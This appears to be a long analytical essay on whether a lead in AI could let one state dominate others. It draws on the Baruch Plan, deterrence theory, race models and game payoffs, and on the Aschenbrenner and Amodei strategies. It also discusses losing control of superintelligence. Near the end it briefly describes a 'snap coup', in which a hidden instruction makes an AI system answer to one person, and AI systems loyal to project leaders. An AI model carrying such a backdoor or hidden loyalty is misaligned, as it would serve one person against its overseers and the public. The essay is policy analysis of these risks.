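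Fearon's argument is the more convincing one when the defender has time to adapt. Hiding a few weapons is easier than finding all of them, and a leader considering an attack must be nearly certain of success. His case is weaker against a very sudden lead, because decoys, new submarine bases and disconnected networks all take years to set up, and he accepts that speed of implementation could matter in conventional war. But the attacker faces the same delays, since it has to build whatever weapons a superintelligence designs and train forces to use them. Fearon also expects that even a partial improvement in one side's ability to strike first would set off a costly and dangerous arms race as the other side restored its deterrent.

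Fearon's conclusion applies only to countries protected by nuclear weapons. Nine states have them. Most others have no such protection, and some rely on a nuclear ally that might itself be the dominant state. Fearon expects AI to make ordinary forces more effective against opponents without nuclear weapons, much as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once several states have it, since attacking troops have to cross open ground, but this would do little to protect a country without AI.

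### Cyber power and dependence

A state can use cyberattacks to coerce another without invading it. A six-month lead could matter more in cyberattacks than in tanks or submarines, because software needs no factory and a newly discovered flaw is useful at once. But the advantage can disappear quickly if the victim repairs the flaw or another state's models find it too. Fearon notes that cutting off a nuclear power's communications would probably disable its forces only for a time, so an attacker would have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government. If both sides had similar tools, neither could trust its own systems to work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war. He worries more about one state being able to clear its own networks of intruders while disabling its opponent's. That could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least briefly, though he doesn't know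 whether such a capability is realistic.

AI might also let a state influence what people in other countries believe, which is one of the mechanisms CNAS lists. Fearon thinks it is fanciful that AI could persuade large majorities of whatever its owner wanted. He expects influence campaigns to produce more division and distrust, which would weaken other countries without giving anyone control over them.

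Dependence on foreign AI is the only route to control for which there is direct evidence today, and it requires neither superintelligence nor an attack. Chatham House observes that developing countries mostly lack their own advanced AI and rely on the United States or China for it. Middle powers have become less willing to regulate strictly because they worry about losing access. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models during a dispute over tax or regulation. Under the republican definition, having that power is already domination, even if no company ever uses it.

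The strength of this hold depends on the alternatives. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and nobody can switch off a copy that a ministry runs on its own machines. A government willing to accept a model six months behind the best can therefore escape much of the pressure from American suppliers. But it still needs chips, and if it turns to China for future models and support, it may have exchanged one dependence for another. Segal doubts that middle powers could ever catch up if advanced models remain enormously expensive and begin to improve themselves.

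### Which states a leader could control

The evidence best supports a limited version of the premise. A state with a large and lasting lead in AI could gain considerable power over countries that have no nuclear weapons and rely on its technology. Controlling every other state, including China, would require much more. AI would have to improve itself so fast that rivals couldn't catch up by copying it, the leader would have to keep its advances from spreading, and its rivals' nuclear countermeasures would have to fail. None of these is impossible, but the present lead of about six months doesn't show that any of them will happen.

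Speed affects all three. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a post on LessWrong, argues that would-be conquerors such as Napoleon succeeded while they moved faster than their opponents could unite, and failed once they slowed down. It predicts American dominance if the transition to superintelligence is fast enough, and openings for China and the middle powers if it takes decades. A commenter replied that after a very fast transition, power might belong to the company that built the AI rather than to the company's home government. If so, calling the United States the likely winner overstates how much its government would control.

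The post suggests watching countries' shares of compute for early signs of such dominance. China's share is still shrinking. The Institute for Progress expects the compute available to China to grow about 1.9-fold in 2027, whereas Stanford HAI finds that the world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

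## The Baruch Plan of 1946: a state with a monopoly offers to give it up

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. That June it proposed to hand the technology to an international authority. The proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, is the only historical case of a state offering to give up a monopoly on a decisive technology.

Some American officials already expected the monopoly to be short. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. A year later the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, wrote in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty mattered much less than whether it would by then be a willing partner in keeping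 the peace. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up the following month.

### An authority that would own the dangerous work

Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee to prepare an American position, and the committee asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the consultants, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of their thinking. Historians usually call the result, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the Acheson-Lilienthal report. In it, the consultants explain that they first looked for a way to ban atomic weapons and have inspectors enforce the ban, but concluded unanimously that this would not work.

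Peaceful and military nuclear programmes use much the same process, so a country could switch from one to the other whenever it liked. Inspecting a single plant that separated uranium by diffusion would take about 300 people, who would have to check the workers as well as the meters. Inspectors couldn't search for a factory whose operating principle they had never heard of, so they would need to know as much as the people trying to deceive them. But few gifted scientists would want a job of auditing and suspicion. Countries would also fear that others were cheating, which would give them a reason to cheat first.

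The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from national governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the uranium mines, refine the ore, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still operate power stations and laboratories under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because a government found separating uranium would be in violation whatever its reason. The scheme was conceivable only because every known route to a bomb began with uranium.

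They also planned to spread the Authority's plants across many countries, so that no state would be left far behind if the Authority collapsed. A weaker part of the plan was "denaturing", adding another isotope to nuclear fuel so that it could power a reactor but not a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that other scientists criticised this idea soon after publication, and denaturing has never become an effective safeguard.

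### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and he revised their plan to let private companies keep mining and refining and to add punishments. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June 1946, proposed that the treaty fix penalties in advance for offences such as building a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to protect a violator.

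Baruch's reason was lack of time. He estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant on its own territory might need twelve months or less. Spreading the plants around the world would reassure each country about the others, but it would also shorten the warning. He thought this would leave other countries too little time for a long debate in the Security Council.

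Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had only after the controls were working and the punishments were in force. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had also left American disarmament until the final stage and had set no date for ending production. Before that stage, the Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could see the survey's results and then withdraw, having given up very little. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace made the same criticism at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium reserves, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

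### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko (1946), replied five days later with *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*. His treaty would ban atomic weapons first and leave most work on controls for later. Countries would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a contemporary press report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Each government would thus punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy, so the Soviet Union would give up nothing in the first step.

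The Soviet Union later softened its position on inspection a little. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that its position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international inspection bodies, according to documents from Stalin's files in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Molotov also accepted that inspectors could make their daily decisions by majority vote, but he did not agree to give up the veto over punishment.

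On 30 December the Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Peter Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the supporters included the other four permanent members of the Security Council, along with Brazil, Egypt and Mexico. In *Letter accepting resignation*, President Truman told Baruch that the result was a tribute to the proposal's fairness. But the vote only sent a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International control*, a history published by the US Department of Energy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just under five years after Bush and Conant had given their estimate of four years. The test surprised most American military and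 intelligence planners.

### Why the plan failed

Because only the United States had the bomb, any order of concessions would have left one side exposed. American forces were demobilising quickly, and Washington saw the bomb as its protection against a much larger Soviet army in Europe. If the United States disarmed first, it would lose that protection before it knew whether the Soviet Union had a secret programme. If the Soviet Union opened its facilities first, it would reveal targets to American bombers in return for only a promise that the United States would disarm later.

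This fear had some basis. Several American generals and commentators favoured a preventive war, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. However, the monopoly fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and knew little about where to drop them. In a general war, the Soviet Union would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year.

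Inspection created a similar conflict. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its survival. Inspectors could locate targets, and their presence could weaken a government that depended on secrecy. Better drafting would not have solved this, because the information needed to reassure Washington would also have endangered Moscow.

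The veto took up much of the public argument but probably mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all considered it irrelevant, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. But the veto protected the Soviet Union from being outvoted. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and Skobel'tsyn expected that any control body would in reality be American. The ten-to-nothing vote is unlikely to have reassured him. Without a veto, a country that expects to lose every vote has few ways to contest the body's decisions.

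There are also good reasons to doubt that either government wanted an agreement. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. By the middle of 1946 American officials were negotiating mainly for propaganda, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, and many of them expected to keep the monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought Soviet industry too backward to catch up soon. The Acheson-Lilienthal report does seem to have been a sincere proposal, but the people who wrote it didn't have the power to carry it out.

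Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that removing any one of these obstacles would not have saved the plan. They think a bargain might have been easier if the two countries had been equal in both conventional and nuclear strength, or if Stalin had died in 1945. Because this is only one case, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, it does not prove that a leading state can never make an acceptable offer. It better supports a narrower lesson, that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Boudreaux and colleagues draw this lesson for AI, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025).

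### Deterrence and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Deterrence took the plan's place. By 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union had built more than 10,000 warheads between them, enough for each to retaliate after an attack. Britain, France and China had also tested bombs by 1964. The UN Commission dissolved in 1952, and in 1957 governments created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Drawing on this history, the blogger Signore Galilei suggests in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

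Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their arsenals for the time being. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and they still have their weapons, so in practice it has allowed a permanent class of nuclear states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew.

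The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets governments run dangerous plants themselves and relies on inspectors to check that they don't misuse them. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 predicted that this kind of arrangement would fail. It has worked better than the report predicted, since only four countries outside the original five have nuclear weapons today. Inspection is only part of the reason, however, because many countries also had allies who promised to protect them or threatened to withdraw support if they built a bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. The strongest states could then agree on restrictions that applied mainly to other countries.

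Whether this counts as preventing domination depends on which countries have to be protected. No state has been able to use nuclear weapons to control all the others, more because of the threat of retaliation than because of any institution. But a country with no bomb and no nuclear ally has little defence if a nuclear power chooses to coerce it, so in republican terms it is still dominated. The treaty protects such a country from a nuclear-armed neighbour, but under it the country also renounces the weapon that might deter a great power. The Cold War shows that a balance of power can stop one state from ruling the rest without strong international institutions, but it did so by leaving several states able to destroy one another, which is a poor standard of safety.

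### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI governance. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, offers examples of failed approaches to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But it is a poor source of institutions to copy. Most of the works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the agency's limits, including its trouble enforcing its own rules, though the idea returned in diplomacy in 2026.

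The most important difference may be that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, which allowed the superpowers to settle for rough equality. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. If there is none, AI rivals may never reach a stable position like the one from which the superpowers negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

AI is also worth far more to civilians than atomic energy was in 1946, when civilian uses were mostly still in the future and governments owned the few plants that mattered. An authority that took over all dangerous AI development would have to take over much of a profitable private industry. But AI's civilian value also gives negotiators something to offer. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals in Hatz's review, would combine domestic regulation with wide sharing of AI's benefits, and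 would restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent under agreed rules. Hatz warns that arrangements run by a club of advanced states could recreate the inequality of the nuclear order.

Knowledge of AI is more widely spread than knowledge of the bomb was, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. The basic physics of the bomb was already public in 1946, as scientists kept explaining to the many Americans who believed in a single "atomic secret". The US government had published a semi-technical account of the project, the Smyth Report, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. The main things other countries lacked were uranium, industrial plant and engineering experience. The nearest equivalents in AI are advanced chips and the skill to use them, which are much scarcer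 than published research.

This is why many proposals treat compute as the equivalent of uranium. Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods early. But chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, and they also do ordinary computing in the same buildings where they train advanced AI. Trained models are even harder to count. Each bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, whereas anyone who steals a trained model can copy it almost for free. Physics also fixed the need for uranium, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

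By the time negotiations began, Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do. Governments still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and its accident risks are harder to picture than a ruined city. However, Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that today's great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and had interests that were less directly opposed.

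The consultants' argument against relying on inspection may apply even more strongly to AI, because an outsider can't easily tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one by looking at the chips. Governments that accept this argument can either do the dangerous work jointly, as several modern proposals suggest, or ban training above some level of compute. Under a ban, as with the Authority's monopoly on uranium, inspectors would only have to establish that the activity was taking place, not judge its purpose.

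## The strategy of getting there first and setting the rules

Under this strategy, the United States would keep its lead in AI, use part of that lead to make AI safe, deny advanced AI to dictatorships, and offer other countries terms once they can no longer catch up. In 1946, by contrast, it offered to give up its lead in nuclear weapons. The strategy's best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who set it out in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argues from nuclear history that American military power stood behind the non-proliferation bargain and that no other approach has ever worked.

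His essays reached people well outside the AI field. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, a case for cooperating with China, Brakel (2024) mentions that Ivanka Trump had reshared them.

### How a lead could buy safety

Aschenbrenner agrees with the opponents of domination that superintelligence could give its first holder a decisive advantage and that a close race for it would be extremely dangerous. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a military advantage as decisive as the coalition's over Iraq in the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition, whose technology was twenty to thirty years ahead, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead.

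In a close race, both sides would rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of what the other might do. With a lead of only two months, the United States could not stop to check its systems without risking that lead. With two years, it could hold back the next system for six months, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it controllable. Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead.

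He doubts that a treaty could do the same job. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals at the end of the Cold War, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, where the first state to cheat could overpower everyone else. Any government alarmed enough about AI to sign would also understand how much it could gain from a few months' head start.

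Aschenbrenner would offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Washington would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the adversaries would accept limits on who could build it and rules on safety. He expects them to agree because they would have no better option.

He also fears what a dictatorship would do with the technology. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who might mutiny, but robots could be perfectly obedient. He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and so trusts systems that can find and correct their mistakes.

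The plan works only with a two-year lead, and the American lead in 2026 is about six and a half months. A single six-month pause would use up nearly all of it. Aschenbrenner could reply that poor security is to blame, since he warned in 2024 that China would copy American advances unless the laboratories protected them. He would be partly right, because copying has already erased much of the lead that the United States should have from its compute. But the plan still gives little guidance to a government with a shorter lead.

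The strategy also needs somebody with the authority to give up some of the lead by slowing down. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American laboratories will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-led project backed by trillions of dollars from Congress and a coalition of democracies. When Dubach (2026) checked his forecasts in May 2026 for *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, most of those about technology were holding up, but the merger, the funding and the coalition had not happened, although some of the deadlines had not yet passed. The lead therefore still belongs to competing companies, which Aschenbrenner says would have to coordinate before any of them could slow down.

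### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and, if possible, make that advantage last. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies without a serious rival. In a later essay on export controls, he argued that it would be unsafe for China to have equally good AI, because China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses and might take a commanding lead.

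*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, quotes both essays. It distinguishes the dominance doctrine, that the first state with superintelligence will overpower the rest, from the extinction doctrine, that humans will lose control of it. People in the two camps largely agree about how fast AI will improve and what superintelligence could do, but disagree about whether anyone will have learned to control it by the time it exists. The survey also finds that people who want democracies to win rarely predict confidently that they will.

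Amodei has since paid more attention to the danger from democracies themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still wants to arm them with AI, but "carefully and within limits". He compares them to an immune system, which the body needs but which can attack it. His ranking of who might use AI to seize power puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, followed by undemocratic countries with large data centres and then AI companies, including his own. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes his rule that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

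Amodei remains sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, though he thinks governments might manage to cooperate against biological weapons, since even dictatorships don't want bioterrorism. He returned to the subject in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he mainly wants like-minded democracies to cooperate, using supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies. He compares a country with AI fighting one without it to Marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

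Anthropic supports strict controls on chip exports and policies that help democracies keep their lead. These measures also benefit the company, and The Decoder reports that critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition. That is a reason to check Anthropic's claims about China against other evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

A coalition also has to share what it builds. The day after Amodei published his June essay, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). If Washington can cut off foreign users at a day's notice, its partners have reason to ask what membership would guarantee them.

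### American policy since 2025

American officials have talked about this strategy more than they have carried it out. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. In January 2025, the day after taking office, President Trump backed Stargate, a private venture to build data centres. Its investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, while the original Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025).

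The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". *Please don't win the AI race* quotes Trump as saying that America started the AI race and "is going to win it". In September 2026, Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was leading China and everyone else.

Aschenbrenner wanted the US government to guard its lead and then use it to work on safety. Trump's administration has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports, and Rendall and colleagues find that it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. They note that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, a group that included most of the government's AI staff. This record doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's argument about what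 a responsible leader could do, but it makes it harder to assume that the actual leader would do it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model of when competitors skimp on safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

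A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is small, even a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous if it won, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both make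 the outcome more dangerous.

If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. This formalizes Aschenbrenner's case for a lead. At e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.4 has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster, and doubling the lead to 0.8 reduces the chance to 20 percent.

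Halving the enmity would reduce the risk by as much as doubling the lead. The enmity in this formula is the follower's, because Δ/e is the level of safety at which the follower stops gaining by taking more risks to overtake the leader. If a country doubles its lead by means that make its rival twice as afraid of losing, it is no safer than before. A promise of lasting military superiority could well frighten a rival that much.

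In the remaining version, teams know their own capability but nobody else's. A team with capability x then chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so only weak teams take risks. The formulas for the three versions give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
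| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In most of these results, fewer competitors means less danger. With no information, extra teams add danger once there are enough of them to make anyone cut corners, and with public information they always add danger. The exception is when capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams.

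A later model supports them on this point. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting an industry among more competitors shifts its resources toward speed.

These findings support having fewer competitors, but they don't establish how to reduce the number. One country could defeat the others, as in the argument for a singleton, but governments could also merge their projects or agree that most of them will not build the technology. A merger would also reduce enmity. The model leaves out war, theft and what the winner does to everyone else, so it can't show that a dominant state would be safe to live under.

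Showing a rival how close the race is may be dangerous when nothing restrains either side, and useful when they have agreed to slow down. In the model, ignorance is safest, because teams that know they are close together take more risks. This seems to count against international inspections, which would tell each side how far the other had got, but the teams in the model make only one choice and cannot reach an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that choose how fast to advance, and found that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a safe pace.

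### Why winning might not bring security

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that those assumptions make racing self-defeating. If superintelligence would let the United States overpower China, Chinese leaders have good reason to treat an American project to build it as a threat to their country's survival. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres or chip factories and hope to avoid nuclear retaliation.

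The United States could escape this danger only if China failed to understand the importance of superintelligence, didn't notice the American project, or thought it had a good chance of winning the race. If China didn't understand, it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry. The project is unlikely to stay secret, because it would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity. And if China thought it could win, the race would be close, so the United States wouldn't have enough of a lead to use some of it for safety. The comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner recommends is therefore the kind most likely to provoke an attack.

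This argument is strong but incomplete, because China might understand the danger, see that it was losing and still decide that war with a nuclear power was worse. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a full nuclear exchange would threaten China as much as American superintelligence would, so they focus on limited attacks. No one knows whether Chinese leaders would believe that an attack would stay limited.

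Their argument about control doesn't depend on what China decides. A system could overpower every army and every rival AI only if it improved very quickly, since slower progress would give other countries time to catch up or intervene. But rapid improvement also makes a system hardest to control, because methods that worked on one system might fail on a far more capable one before anyone could develop replacements. People who expect a decisive advantage should therefore expect a higher risk of losing control than people who don't.

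Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in a race: losing it, starting a war and losing control of AI. Those who want to race give surprisingly little attention to the risk of losing, although at most one country can win and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. Rendall and colleagues also find it unclear how Aschenbrenner expects the race to end. He seems to assume that China would not attack first, and that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting American rules or disarm it with acceptable losses.

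They would rather governments share research on controlling AI, even with rivals. No country benefits when a rival loses control of superintelligence, just as neither superpower wanted the other to launch a missile by accident. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark goes further and calls the coalition strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests.

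### Two games and what winning is worth

Those who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that nobody raced and will race only if it expects the other to. Invented payoffs show how little separates the two games:

| Your choice | The other side restrains itself | The other side races |
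|---|---|---|
| Restrain yourself | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 (trust dilemma) or 5 (prisoner's dilemma) | 2 |

If the other side will restrain itself with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average. If racing while the other side restrains itself is worth 3, racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, on average. Restraint is then better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, or when p is above two thirds. If racing alone is instead worth 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p on average, which is greater than 4p for every p, so racing is always better.

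Inspections can prevent a race by making each side confident enough that the other will hold back, but only while racing alone is worth less than 4, the value of mutual restraint. If racing alone is worth more, a state would race even if it knew for certain that its rival had stopped. An agreement would then need penalties large enough to make winning unattractive, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could do this when states think their survival is at stake.

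The value of racing depends on how likely a government thinks it is to win safely. Suppose a secure victory is worth 6, while a war, loss of control or a seizure of power at home would each reduce that to 0. If the dangers are independent, a government that gives itself an 80 percent chance of avoiding each one has about a 51 percent chance of avoiding all three, so racing is worth about 3.1. At 95 percent for each, it is worth about 5.1. Racing is better than an alternative worth 4 only if the chance of avoiding each danger is above about 87 percent. Two governments with the same goals could therefore disagree about whether to race because one is slightly more optimistic.

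The two sides may also have different payoffs. If mutual restraint is worth 4 to each, but racing alone is worth 5 to Washington and only 3 to Beijing, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing can see this and will race too, because it gets 2 if both race and 0 if only Washington does. Both end up with 2 instead of 4, so one overconfident government is enough to cause a race.

If the race is a trust dilemma, making a shared race look worse encourages restraint. Suppose both sides racing is worth 0.5 to each instead of 2, while racing alone is still worth 3. Restraint is then the best choice whenever the probability that the other side also holds back is above one third. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

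They also give an example in which racing makes sense. The United States is 90 percent sure it can control superintelligence, but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it races, because racing carries a 10 percent risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20 percent risk. Reliable inspections would reverse the decision if they brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent.

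Coe and Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to reassure a rival usually reveals military secrets too. Arms control works best for technologies that are easy to tell apart from civilian ones and that the economy doesn't depend on. Ordinary AI meets neither condition. A superintelligence project might meet both, because it would need unusually large data centres and nobody yet relies on what it would produce. But better algorithms or training spread across many sites could make such a project harder to tell apart from civilian AI.

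RAND has also studied the problem in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Rendall and colleagues cite this paper in identifying a key question, which is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. If it could not, both winning and racing would be worth much less.

### Whether China is racing

In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese government would start racing to superintelligence once it understood what was at stake, and that it could then outbuild the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked. He expected electricity to limit the largest projects more than chips would, and thought China could probably make enough chips of its own. He was right that China would have plenty of electricity, but chips have held it back far more than he expected.

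In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues looked for signs that China was racing to build superintelligence. They did not find the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, or obvious public signs, in what China said or did, that it was trying to get there first. They trace much of the American talk of a race to lobbying by technology companies, which they compare to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

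The evidence on the other side is mostly about companies, such as Alibaba, which has a roadmap toward superintelligence. But a company can try to catch up with the leaders for profit, and a fast follower that learns from American models isn't necessarily trying to overtake them. Public evidence can't rule out a secret state programme, but if Katzke and Futerman are right that one would be very hard to hide, the lack of visible signs is some evidence against it.

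China therefore appears to be competing hard in AI without a national drive for superintelligence. This matters most in a trust dilemma, where the United States could start a race that neither side wanted because it believes China is already racing. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that China's restraint may not last once AI becomes more powerful, and that by then it would be too late to prepare. This is reasonable, but it is a stronger argument for better security and closer monitoring of China than for racing now.

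### Who would control the winner

The coalition strategy relies on the winner remaining a democracy. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat every foreign army would also give the people who controlled it an advantage over their own army, courts and legislature. Congress could hardly oversee an agency with that much power, and courts could not enforce rulings against it. A race would add to the danger by forcing the project to move quickly and in secret.

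Amadori and colleagues warn that an engineer or a hacker might stage a "snap coup" by inserting a hidden instruction that makes the AI system answer to one person. They quote Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who think AI project leaders pose the greatest risk of this kind, especially leaders who have already replaced their staff with AI systems loyal to them.

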